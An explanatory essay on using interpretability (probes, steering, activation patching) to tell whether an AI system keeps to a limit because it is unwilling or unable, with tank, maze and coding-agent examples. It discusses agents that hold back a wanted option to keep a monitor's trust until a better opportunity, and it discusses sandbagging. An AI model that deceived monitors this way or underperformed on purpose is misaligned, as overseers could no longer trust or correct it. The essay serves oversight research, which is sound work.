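# Using model internals to tell unwillingness from inability in AI systems

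## Why can behaviour not show whether a system is unwilling or unable?

A limit here is any level or boundary that an AI system stays within, whatever the reason, such as a sum that a trading program never exceeds or a folder that a coding agent never opens. The system may stay within the limit because it aims to, or because it has no workable way past it. An unwilling system should keep to the limit as it grows more capable, while an unable one will keep to it only until it is capable enough to get past it. Behaviour alone often can't show which kind of system it is, and in some settings this is provable. AI safety researchers have therefore proposed examining the system's internal computation, a line of work called interpretability.

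Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, starts with the example of a locked door, which makes a person unable to enter whether or not they want to. In Wang's logic, an agent is unable to ensure an outcome when others can counter every action open to it. An agent may also have an action that would ensure the outcome and not choose it. Applying this definition requires a full list of the agent's possible actions, which nobody has for a large neural network. An observer can see only what the system did under the conditions someone arranged.

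An ability is missing if the system cannot carry out the task even with nothing holding it back, and withheld if the system can carry out the task but does not do so under the conditions observed. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar distinction between latent capabilities, which can be brought out by prompting or by directly changing the model's internal state, and absent ones, which require explicit training. Withheld abilities are latent, but many latent abilities are not withheld and have not appeared only because nobody has yet asked for them in the right way. Asking the system about its abilities doesn't help much either, because language models (networks trained to produce text) sometimes state that they can't do things they can do, as Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* documents.

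### Three agents with the same record

Suppose three artificial agents each control the amount of water in a tank, x litres. Agent A values an amount by −|x − 100|, so 100 litres is best and each litre above or below that lowers the value by one. Agent B values an amount by x, so more is always better. Agent C has no goal for x and follows a fixed list of valve settings, one for each situation its designers foresaw. During training, the pump cannot raise the water above 60 litres, and C's settings happen to fill the tank to 60.

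Every amount that the agents can reach in training lies below 100. There |x − 100| equals 100 − x, and therefore

A's value = −(100 − x) = x − 100.

For these amounts, A's value is B's value minus 100, so both agents rank the amounts the same way. Both prefer 60 litres to 59, and 59 to 58. They also agree about gambles over these amounts, because B's expected value is the expected number of litres and A's is that number minus 100. For example, a coin toss between 0 and 60 litres averages 30 litres, so both agents choose it over a certain 29 litres and turn it down for a certain 31.

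Gambles often distinguish goals that produce the same plain rankings. An agent that valued x litres at −(x − 100)² would also prefer more water at every level below 100, but it would choose a certain 30 litres (value −4,900) over the coin toss (average value −5,800), while B is indifferent between them. Gambles within the training range do not distinguish A from B, however. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that two reward functions lead to the same optimal choices in every task exactly when they differ by a constant across all states. A and B differ by a constant only across states up to 100 litres, but training contains no states above that level.

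Suppose a larger pump raises the reachable amount to 500 litres. A fills the tank to 100 and stops, while B fills it to 500. They are then offered a choice between a certain 90 litres and a coin toss for 0 or 300. B takes the toss because it averages 150 litres. A takes the 90 because it loses only 10 points that way, and would lose 150 on average with the toss. C applies its old settings, which may yield 60 litres or 480 with the new pump, and does nothing to correct the result in either case.

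Before the new pump arrived, all three logs showed the same limit of 60 litres, which the pump had set, so an observer could not have told from them that A would later stop at 100. An observer could have identified C earlier by making a hole in the tank, since A and B would compensate for the leak and C would not, unless its list included leaks. No such test separates A from B below 100 litres. Different mechanisms can produce similar performance outside invented examples too. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes agents built to visit as wide a range of states and actions as they can, which may perform as well as agents built to maximise a reward, though their behaviour is more varied.

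### Five explanations of an unbroken limit

Behaviour in real systems has more possible explanations than in the tank example. Suppose a coding agent has the task of repairing a failing program. It has never edited a file outside its project folder, although such an edit would sometimes have been the quickest repair. An option is any action or plan that a system could take, whether or not the system considers it. Here, the option is editing a file outside the folder. At least five explanations fit the agent's log.

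An agent repairing a program may leave files elsewhere unedited for several different reasons. Its goal may be to repair the program and leave everything else alone. Its computation may never generate "edit a file elsewhere" as an option. It may consider the edit but expect it to fail, for instance because it predicts that the operating system will deny permission. Training may have installed a block triggered by surface cues, such as a file path that resembles the ones in its refusal examples, without any weighing of outcomes. Or the agent may favour the edit and expect it to succeed, but hold back for another end, such as keeping a monitor's trust until a better opportunity comes.

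These explanations disagree about what one should find inside the system, and about what it will do when circumstances change.

| Explanation | Does the network represent the option? | Does it predict success? | What drives the rejection? | What happens once someone supplies the ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is part of the goal | Perhaps; it has little reason to work the option out | Makes no difference | The low value of the outcome | The system stays within the limit |
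| The option never arises | No | No prediction exists | Nothing, since no rejection takes place | No change until something suggests the option; then the goal decides |
| The option looks unworkable | Yes | No | The low predicted chance of success | It goes past the limit after registering the change |
| A trained block fires | Perhaps, or only the cues that set off the block | Makes no difference | Surface cues in the input | It stays within the limit while the cues are present, and may go past under other wording |
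| The option is wanted but held back | Yes | Yes | The predicted cost to another end | It stays within the limit until holding back stops paying |

Some of these rows are hard to tell apart. An agent that is content at 100 litres has no reason to compute how it might reach 101, so a limit in the goal can leave as little trace of the option in the network as a failure to think of it. Describing the option in the prompt and examining how the network processes it can help separate these two cases. The more worrying pair is a limit in the goal and a wanted option held back. In both cases, the network may represent the option and predict success, and the system still doesn't take the option when it gains the ability, at least while someone is watching. The two cases differ only in why the system rejects the option.

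Causes can also overlap. A coding agent might have a trained block and also expect to lack permission, in which case removing only one would leave the limit in place. The terms are also imprecise. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination. The drone sets a pizza down in traffic because its belief is false, though its goal hasn't changed. According to the paper, mathematicians have yet to define goals and beliefs precisely enough to measure either in an AI system. "Part of the goal" in the table is therefore a working description that different experimenters may interpret differently.

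### Measuring ability first

Behaviour can say something about willingness if the tester finds out separately what the system is able to do. The most careful attempt of this kind comes from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it with a ratio:

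GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return at this ability − random return)

Return is the sum of rewards on the task, averaged over attempts. The random return is the return of a policy that picks its actions uniformly at random. The best return at this ability is what the agent would earn if it made full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, so a clumsy agent can score 1 on a task it performs badly. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 means the tester has misjudged the agent's ability.

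The denominator is hard to determine because nobody observes the best return directly. Everitt and colleagues estimate it from subtasks, in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible two-block tower from three to five blocks. It may measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. They first have the model estimate heights alone and record its errors. They then simulate the tower task 10,000 times. Each time, they draw a set of blocks, add recorded errors to the true heights, and stack the two blocks that look tallest. The average simulated tower height is what the model should reach if it measures as carefully as it can.

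Other tasks follow the same pattern but have more subtasks. To divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, the model has to generate possible arrangements, evaluate the tower heights in each, and select the best one. A harder version adds execution, so the model must also build the arrangement it chose, while one action in five turns into a random one and excerpts from Wikipedia interrupt the status reports.

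In March and April 2025, the team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since overtaken by newer models. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, which corresponds to a score of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored so close to 1 on the measuring tasks that the team could not tell whether they fell short there. Every model took fewer measurements per block when height estimation was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, then took only one per block. GPT-4 and GPT-4o executed building plans almost perfectly in isolation, but did no better than the other models when execution came at the end of a longer task. The longer text in the larger tasks did not explain the drop. A system prompt telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance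 on the tower task, but it still performed well below its ability.

This is good evidence that an ability can go unused, and that task scores mix ability with something else. It depends on several assumptions, most of which the team states. The model has to understand how the subtasks fit together, or the tester will mistake a planning failure for a lack of drive. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always seem to have understood, although all of them needed prompting before they reliably recognised that their first arrangement might not be the best. The method also assumes that a small subtask demands less goal-directedness than a large one. If a model also tries less hard on the subtasks, the tester underestimates its ability, which lowers the denominator and raises the goal-directedness score. Sandbagging, performing below one's true ability on a test, would have this effect.

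The score also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and these background aims could conflict with measuring repeatedly. A low score is therefore not enough to tell whether a model left its ability unused because of a rival goal, a trained habit or something more calculated.

When the instruction is to collect as much water as possible in the tank, the ratio separates A from B only once both can collect more than 100 litres. If random valve settings average 30 litres with the small pump, then A, B and C all reach the maximum of 60 and score 1. With the large pump, random settings might average 250 litres, and A's 100 litres would score (100 − 250)/(500 − 250), or −0.6, while B would score 1.

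Testers can sometimes supply the missing ability themselves. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, tests a single step of a task without help, with the right answers to the steps it depends on, and with wrong answers to them. If performance jumps when the model has the right answers, the weakness is in the earlier steps. Similarly, a tester can give a system the password it lacks and see whether it then crosses a limit. The method works only for prerequisites the tester has thought of and limits the tester can safely let the system cross.

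### What a perfect record can rule out

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer could learn from an agent's behaviour under generous conditions. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world, always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model, and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the training environment. The observer has the full statistics of decisions and outcomes in that environment. They then ask whether, when the environment changes, the observer can name even one decision that the agent will certainly not take.

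Bellot and colleagues' running example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. In the training population, blood pressure varies naturally, and 40% of patients are at a level called z. The AI then moves to patients who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at z. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both reproduce the training statistics exactly. Under the first, treatment 1 now succeeds in 80% of patients and treatment 0 in 20%. Under the second, treatment 1 succeeds in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. An AI that believes the first model prescribes treatment 1 and an AI that believes the second prescribes treatment 0, but the hospital cannot tell from the record which AI it has.

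The general theorem gives the exact condition for ruling a decision out. When the agent sees no other information about the case, it comes down to this. The observer can exclude decision d* if, for some alternative d,

P(success and z, under d) > P(success and z, under d*) + P(not z, under d*).

The left side is the worst case for the alternative, since it counts only the successes that occurred while z held by itself. The right side is the best case for d*, since it counts every patient outside z as a possible success. In the medical example, excluding treatment 0 would require 0.4 to exceed 0.2 + 0.6, and it falls short by 0.4. Excluding treatment 1 would require 0.2 to exceed 0.4 + 0.6, and it falls short by 0.8. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so when it fails, no other analysis of the same record can exclude d*. As z becomes rarer in training, the left side shrinks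 towards 0 and the right side grows towards 1. In the extreme case, a system has never approached a limit, and the record contains almost no evidence about what happens beyond it.

Records from several environments tighten the bounds. If the agent learns only that something has changed, without learning how, the observer can exclude nothing. These results assume that the agent's goal is known but its beliefs are not. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that training has left with a private goal that merely correlates with the one on which its developers score it. With no assumption about the correlation, the agent's behaviour puts no constraint on what it might choose in the new setting. If at least 90% of the outcomes that count as successes for the developers also count as successes for the agent, behaviour still provides some constraint, but in the medical example the shortfalls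 grow from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.64 and 0.82.

However, *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can achieve goals with sufficiently many steps, even if it often fails, an algorithm can extract an accurate world model from its policy alone. Behaviour should therefore reveal more about the beliefs of capable systems than about those of weak ones. The paper also notes that agents with short horizons or low success rates need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions. Transitions past a limit that the system has never crossed are uncommon almost by definition, so I expect the extracted model to be sparsest there.

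Research on inferring goals faces the same difficulty. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to reconstruct an agent's reward function from its actions, but many reward functions usually fit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer who can choose the environments needs only a few to remove the troublesome part of this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, similarly show that if an agent's choices are partly random, observing it in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. For the tank, the environment that would settle the question is the one with the large pump, but nobody wants to run that test when the limit guards against something dangerous.

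Both results also assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function paired with a planner, which converts the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. Any reward function can then fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. In one pair, the planner maximises a reward for doing exactly what the agent does. In a second, which is agent C, there is effectively no reward and the planner produces the same behaviour regardless. In a third, the planner minimises the reverse of the first pair's reward. All three pairs predict the same actions in every situation, so watching the agent do more tasks cannot distinguish them. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because these degenerate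 pairs are among the simplest available.

In these terms, an unwilling system is limited by its reward and an unable one by its planner, but behaviour does not determine how to divide a system into the two. People interpret each other, and animals, by assuming they already know one of the two. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a dog near unattended food, whose beliefs one can infer from its actions because its desires are hardly in doubt. With language models, both the beliefs and the goals are often uncertain.

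Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem treats the agent as a map from situations to actions. Two networks can share that map but compute it differently, and researchers can inspect the computation. They still have to decide which internal quantity counts as a goal, so inspection adds evidence but still requires assumptions.

### Tools for looking inside

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. In a language model, each layer produces one list for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Each list has 2,880 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record all of these activations.

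A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen property from a model's activations. They fit it to activations from inputs for which they know the answer, then test it on new inputs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes towards a goal square, and trained probes to predict what each square contained (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, classified 39.1% of squares correctly. A probe with one hidden layer classified 75.7% correctly.

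The decoded maps were blurry but useful. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the agent was pursuing its goal with a poor picture of the maze. Some of that agreement must be luck, since there are only four possible moves. Still, in this small case, the maps helped distinguish a lack of ability from the lack of a goal, which the moves alone could not have done.

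One can treat a list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which one property varies. The weights of a linear probe define such a direction, and a point's position along it gives the probe's reading. A feature is a recurring activation pattern that seems to stand for one concept. An automatic method finds features without a list of concepts to look for. Researchers then name the features based on the inputs that activate them, so the names are guesses of varying quality.

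Probes and features can indicate whether a network represents an option and whether it predicts success, but they cannot establish what causes it to reject the option, because a network may carry information it never uses. To test for causes, researchers intervene on the activations. Steering means adding or removing a direction in the activations during a run and observing how behaviour changes. If removing a direction made agent A exceed 100 litres, that direction would have had some part in the limit, though a large enough change can also disrupt a network in ways unrelated to its goals. Patching means copying activations from one run into another. An experimenter might copy some activations from a run in which the coding agent has permission to edit outside files into a run in which it does not, and see whether the plan changes.

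Changing activations where a probe can read information does not always change a model's behaviour. When Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids with the agent or the goal in a different place, the model chose different moves only if they patched every layer at once, at either the tokens that described the grid or the token just before the move. Patching a single layer at the formatting tokens, where their probes had read the map, had no effect.

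## Can a probe find a goal, or a limit on a goal, inside a system?

A household thermostat keeps a room's temperature within a limit, using a thermometer to measure the temperature and a dial to set the target. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) uses the thermostat as a very simple example of a system with both a representation (the room is at 60 degrees) and a goal (the room is at 70). Suppose a room never gets warmer than 65 degrees. The dial may be set to 65, so that the furnace shuts off when the room reaches that temperature. Or the dial may be set to 70 and the furnace may be too weak for the weather, so that it runs all day. Taking off the thermostat's cover and checking the dial shows which explanation is correct.

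If a neural network contains a goal, or a limit on a goal, nobody has labelled where it is. A probe can help search for it, but researchers first have to decide what would count as finding it.

### What it takes to represent a goal

Chalmers works with propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief or desire towards a proposition such as *the tank holds 100 litres*. Identifying one takes more than decoding the active concepts, because *kill* and *humans* are active both in a system that represents *kill humans* and in one that represents *don't kill humans*. It also takes more than decoding the whole proposition, because *the tank holds 100 litres* could be something the system aims for, something it predicts, or a sentence it has just read in the prompt.

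Philosophers who study beliefs in language models have worked out conditions that also apply, with some changes, to goals. One is that the activations must carry information about the content of the belief or goal. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) points out that smoke carries information about fire in this sense. Its main example is a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

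The system must also use that information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes this from Harding (2023) as a separate criterion. The Othello network meets this criterion too. Chalmers reports that when researchers edited its activations so that a black tile became white, the network chose moves that suited the edited board.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add a requirement they call uniformity, that the same way of decoding should work across subjects. They had earlier examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. The probes scored over 80% on a set of common facts that contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the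 original sentences, and nobody had noticed because those sentences never separated the two. A goal probe could fail in the same way. If every prompt that asks for more water is also longer, the probe may be measuring length.

Harding also requires that the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this criterion redundant for beliefs, since anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly, and *Representation in large language models* omits it. The criterion needs rewording for goals, because an agent that wants 100 litres in a tank that currently holds 60 has made no mistake. But the agent can misread an instruction to stop at 100 as an instruction to stop at 1,000. Such cases are useful because, if the probe's output is 1,000 and the agent fills the tank past 100, the activations predicted the behaviour better than the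 instruction did.

Training a probe for goals is also harder than training one for beliefs, because researchers need systems whose goals they already know, rather than just inputs for which they know the facts. Chalmers notes that without independent information about a system's goals, it is unclear how to extend the method to them. Researchers could give the system a goal, by instruction or by training, and use that goal as the correct answer. But the probe may then learn to recognise the instruction, whether or not the system has adopted the goal.

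### If goals are only patterns in behaviour

Some philosophers think a system can have a goal that isn't located in any one part of it. On Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", we treat a thing as having beliefs and desires when doing so is a good way to predict its behaviour. On interpretationism, the broader view, a system has attitudes if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour as a whole. Lederman and Mahowald explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that this requires no particular internal counterpart, such as a neuron for each belief. Goldstein and Lederman apply the approach to desires in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). If this view is right, a probe's failure to find a goal does not show that the system lacks one.

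In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that behavioural and internal methods both have problems defining what a goal is and where it begins and ends. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) gives a more practical version of the problem by distinguishing believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on for now. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the stakes, because acceptance shifts with the stakes and belief should not. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones would probably give the same reading for a believed claim and an accepted one. Similarly, one agent may hold a limit as part of its goal while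 another goes along with it for the present task, and a probe fitted to a single kind of task has no data that would separate them.

The interpretationist objection is much weaker if behaviour includes what a system would do in situations that have not arisen. On this view, agents A and B in the tank example still have different goals, because with the larger pump A would stop at 100 litres and B would not. Nobody has observed this difference, but activations can be evidence about future behaviour, even for someone who thinks that the goal consists in the behaviour. Similarly, a doctor can use a blood test result to predict a fever without treating the result as the fever itself.

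Chalmers also points out that interpreting a system can draw on more than its behaviour. Donald Davidson's original programme restricted the interpreter to behaviour, but David Lewis's version allows all the physical facts about the subject, and behaviour-only programmes have since lost favour. Herrmann and Levinstein give a reason for using internal evidence that is specific to language models. Researchers know much less about the behaviour of these models than about that of people, but they can read and change every activation and restart the model from exactly the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein were writing in 2024 about models that mostly produced text. Agents that carry out long tasks now leave much more behaviour to study, but internal access is still as good as it was then.

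Friedman and Duede's point about contexts still holds despite these replies. They want to keep internal methods but tie them to tests of behaviour in varied settings. A probe that has not been checked against such tests is weak evidence about what an agent will do in a new setting.

### How researchers train a probe

To find out whether a model's activations encode what is in a square of a maze, researchers run the model on many mazes and record the list of activations, h, at a chosen layer and token. They pair each list with the square's correct label (wall, open, agent or goal).

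A linear probe then gives each label c a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant: w_c · h + b_c. To turn the scores into probabilities, it uses a function called softmax:

P(c | h) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the labels, so the probabilities add up to 1. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, write the same formula with all the weights in one matrix. With two labels and scores of 1.5 for "goal" and 1.0 for "open", the probe gives "goal" a probability of 4.48/(4.48 + 2.72), or about 62%.

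Training adjusts the probe's weights and constants to make the average of −log P(right label) as small as possible. This loss is 0.47 when the probe assigns the right label 62% probability and 4.6 when it assigns 1%, so confident mistakes raise the average most. The model itself stays unchanged. To predict a number, such as a distance, researchers drop the softmax, use the single score w · h + b as the prediction, and minimise the squared error.

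*Conditional probing* (2021) gives a formal account of probing that requires a separate dataset for the final test. The strength of the evidence from that test depends on how much the new examples differ from those used to train the probe. The truth probes that Herrmann and Levinstein examined failed on sentences with negations, and testing them on new sentences without negations would not have revealed the failure.

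Researchers can also put a hidden layer between the activations and the scores, which lets the probe combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot. Bartoszcze and colleagues warn that a complex probe may find features that the network does not use. A probe with enough capacity may itself compute the answer from simpler information in the activations. In the maze study by Arghal and colleagues, the nonlinear probe has about 3 million adjustable numbers and the linear one about 14,000, based on the reported layer sizes.

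### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues showed the model the whole grid as text and asked it to take as few steps as possible. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from open floors to mazes without loops. The team counted a move as right if it lay on a shortest path. On average, 97.3% of moves were right on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Every move was right on open floors, compared with 66.6% in the mazes.

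Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping its start and goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. We would expect this of an agent that responds to the layout of the task and ignores its orientation.

The model sometimes picked up a key it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it always collected the key first and always reached the goal. When the team removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few wrong moves were towards the key. In another layout, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent indifferent to the key would do so in about half. It reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

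Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. This is a reasonable guess, but they tested only the model's behaviour. They did not report probing for the value of the key, which could have helped show whether the model pursued the key as a second goal or just moved towards it out of habit.

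#### The decoded maps

To map the grid, the team trained probes on activations from the last three tokens before the model began to reason and the last three after it finished. Each probe received the activations and the column and row of one square, and predicted what the square contained. Repeating this for every square produced the map. The nonlinear probe was right for about 70% of squares overall and did far better than the linear one on 11-by-11 grids.

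The nonlinear probe found 83–99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as goals. The square it rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids. The probe was much worse at finding walls. Map accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned, perhaps because it had already chosen a move and no longer needed the map.

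Arghal and colleagues infer from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the design of the linear probe makes this hard to judge. The linear probe adds a weighted sum of the activations to a weighted sum of the coordinates, so moving one column to the right changes the scores by the same amount in every grid, whatever the activations are. It therefore cannot place the goal at the top left in one maze and at the bottom right in the next. A fairer comparison would train a separate linear probe for each square, so that the activations alone determined that square's label.

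#### Poor knowledge or a missing goal?

On average, 57.9% of wrong moves were right on the decoded map. This result matters most for telling inability from unwillingness, but Arghal and colleagues give no chance baseline for it, and the details make it less convincing than it first appears.

The share was 88.4% on grids with few walls and 37.4% in the mazes. In a maze without loops, each square has one right move and three wrong ones. If the decoded map's single best move is one of those three, an agent that errs at random will match it a third of the time. An agent that avoids walls will match it more often, because it has fewer wrong moves to choose from. So 37.4% could be mostly chance. On grids with few walls, two moves are often equally good, which might raise the chance rate to about a half, still well below 88.4%. The evidence for poor knowledge is therefore strongest on the grids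 where the model made few mistakes, with 5.5% of moves wrong compared with a third in the mazes.

The team also reports how often moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, which was 86.6% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 61.1% on 15-by-15 grids. Combining the rates gives a rough picture of the moves on which the two maps disagreed. On the small grids, about 8.6% of all moves were right only on the real grid and 1.3% only on the decoded map. On the large grids, the figures were 13.1% and 12.8%. If the decoded map were exactly what the model believed when it moved, more moves should have been right only on the decoded map than only on the real grid. On the small grids, the reverse was clearly true. Either the probe missed things the model knew, or the model improved its map while reasoning, since the decoded maps came from activations before the reasoning began.

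When the team allowed three, five or ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps explained more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. The team interprets this as planning under uncertainty. But with more candidates, more moves count as correct whatever the agent is doing, so this result also needs a chance baseline.

#### Plans and patches

To look for plans, the team trained a separate probe to predict the model's next ten moves from three lists of activations. The probe predicted all ten at once so that it couldn't guess later moves from earlier ones. After the model had reasoned, the best probe got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

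Random guessing is a weak baseline, because a decoder could beat it just by learning that agents tend to keep going in the same direction. Arghal and colleagues argue that the decoder was not solving the maze, since a four-layer version did no better overall than a two-layer one. This is some evidence, but the larger decoder may have overfitted because it had only 3,000 training examples. The safest reading is that the activations contain the next move and rough information about the following few. Evidence of planning is clearer in small networks trained on the puzzle game Sokoban.

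The patching experiments tested whether the model used any of this. They used pairs of 7-by-7 grids with no right move in common. In 456 runs that patched only layer 7, 15 or 23, the move never changed, even when the patch covered all the tokens that described the grid. Only patching every layer at once affected the model's moves. At the token just before the answer, this was bound to work, because the patch includes the final activations from which the model computes its answer. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is more informative, since it amounts to showing the model a different grid.

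Single-layer patching can fail even if the model uses the map, because copies of the information may sit at other tokens or layers, or because written reasoning may already state the move. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists reasons to expect this: a concept may not lie along one direction or in one layer, and it may not have a single representation. The paper cites a study that found 800 mutually perpendicular directions that each steered a model towards writing code.

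A more basic problem is that these experiments don't separate the goal from the letter that marks it. The prompt marks the goal square with the letter G, and a probe that locates the square has found where the model represents that letter. A model told to avoid G would need to represent it too. To test for the goal itself, one could run the same grids with instructions to reach G and instructions to avoid it, and look for activations that differ. One would then have to show that changing those activations turned approach into avoidance.

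### Designing a probe for a limit

Among these experiments, a probe for the number of steps left to the goal comes closest to measuring a limit, because a limit on an amount also involves a distance, from the present level to the ceiling. Arghal and colleagues predicted the number of steps with an average error of about three. Their best linear probe accounted for 47% of the variation, slightly more than the nonlinear one. An error of three steps would be too large to tell whether an agent was about to stop, but the result makes it plausible that a model keeps some running estimate of how far it has to go.

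One could probe for a limit directly by giving a language model control of a simulated tank. Each prompt would state the present level x, the ceiling G at which the model should stop, and the highest level P that the pump can reach. The experimenter would vary the ceiling and hold everything else fixed. If G were always 100, the distance to the ceiling would be 100 − x, and a probe could appear to read the distance when it was only reading the level. Varying the ceiling independently of the level prevents this, because the same distance can then occur at different levels. For example, a tank at 40 litres with a ceiling of 60 and a tank at 80 litres with a ceiling of 100 both have 20 litres to go. The rate of flow should vary too, or the model could stop after a fixed number of steps without tracking the level.

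The experimenter would train one probe to predict G and another to predict G − x, and test both on ceilings missing from the training data. Success would prove little, because the ceiling is in the prompt. *Conditional probing* shows how to measure the usable information a representation adds to a baseline. Here the baseline could be the first-layer activations, which contain little beyond the words of the prompt. A second control would mention the same number in another role, such as the amount the tank held last week. If the probe predicts "100" just as well from those prompts, it is responding to the number whether or not it is a limit.

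The network may also represent the limit in terms the experimenter did not think of. Friedman and Duede recall that in the Othello network, sorting the features by colour gave very different results from sorting them by whose turn it was. A network that controls a tank might track the percentage filled, or only whether to keep going, and a probe for litres could then fail even though the network represents the limit. It makes sense to try several versions of the probe before concluding that the network does not represent the limit.

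Next comes the test of use. If the linear probe reads the ceiling as w · h + b, the experimenter can raise its reading from G to G′ with the smallest possible change to the activations:

h′ = h + ((G′ − G) / |w|²) w

Making this change at every step, with G = 100 and G′ = 150, should cause the model to fill the tank to 150 litres if it uses that direction to decide when to stop. A change of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect. If changing one layer has no effect, the maze results suggest trying several layers together.

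Even a clean shift from 100 to 150 litres would not prove that the direction encodes the goal, because the intervention could have changed the model's estimate of the water level instead. A thermostat overheats a room by five degrees whether its dial is set five degrees too high or its thermometer reads five degrees too low. Likewise, a model that underestimates the level by 50 litres will stop 50 litres late. So the experimenter should also ask the model how full the tank is, or train a probe for the level. If the intervention changed only the goal, the model's answer or the probe's reading should stay correct.

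The same approach can separate a ceiling in the goal from a ceiling that the model thinks it cannot pass. An agent that wants as much water as possible up to G, and knows that the pump reaches P, should plan to fill the tank to whichever is smaller. Suppose the experimenter has found one direction for each quantity and can steer them separately:

| Ceiling in the goal (G) | Pump's maximum (P) | Planned level | Planned level after steering G to 150 | Planned level after steering P to 500 |
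|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| 100 | 300 | 100 | 150 | 100 |

In the first row, the model stops because it expects the pump to fail, so changing its belief about the pump makes a difference and changing its goal does not. In the second row, the reverse is true. Planned levels matter here because the real pump would still stop at 60 litres whatever the model believed. Steering P would reveal the model's other limit at 100 litres without anyone having to supply the larger pump.

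All of this concerns limits stated in the prompt. The limits that worry safety researchers are more likely to come from training, so the experimenter cannot vary them by editing a sentence. One could train several test models, which are models deliberately given a known hidden trait, to stop at different levels that their prompts never mention, and then check whether a probe fitted to stated ceilings also works on these trained ones. A failure would be hard to interpret, because training may have shifted the directions in each copy, the trained limit might be encoded differently from the stated one, or the network might stop at 100 litres without representing any ceiling, as agent C does with its list of valve settings.

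## Can one trace why a network drops a plan?

Steering a direction can show that it affects where a model stops filling a tank, but not how the model came to reject 150 litres or whether it ever considered that amount. To find that out, researchers would have to follow a single plan through the computation, from where it appears to where it disappears. They have done most of this in a small network that plays a puzzle game, and some of it in a language model.

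### What a full trace would contain

For the coding agent that never edits a file outside its project folder, a full trace of one rejection would identify four things. The first is the activations that represent the option of editing the outside file. The second is the activations that represent the predicted outcome, such as a repaired program or a denied permission. The third is the option's score, a quantity that raises or lowers the chance that the agent acts on it. The fourth is the cause that lowers this score until the option no longer affects what the agent does.

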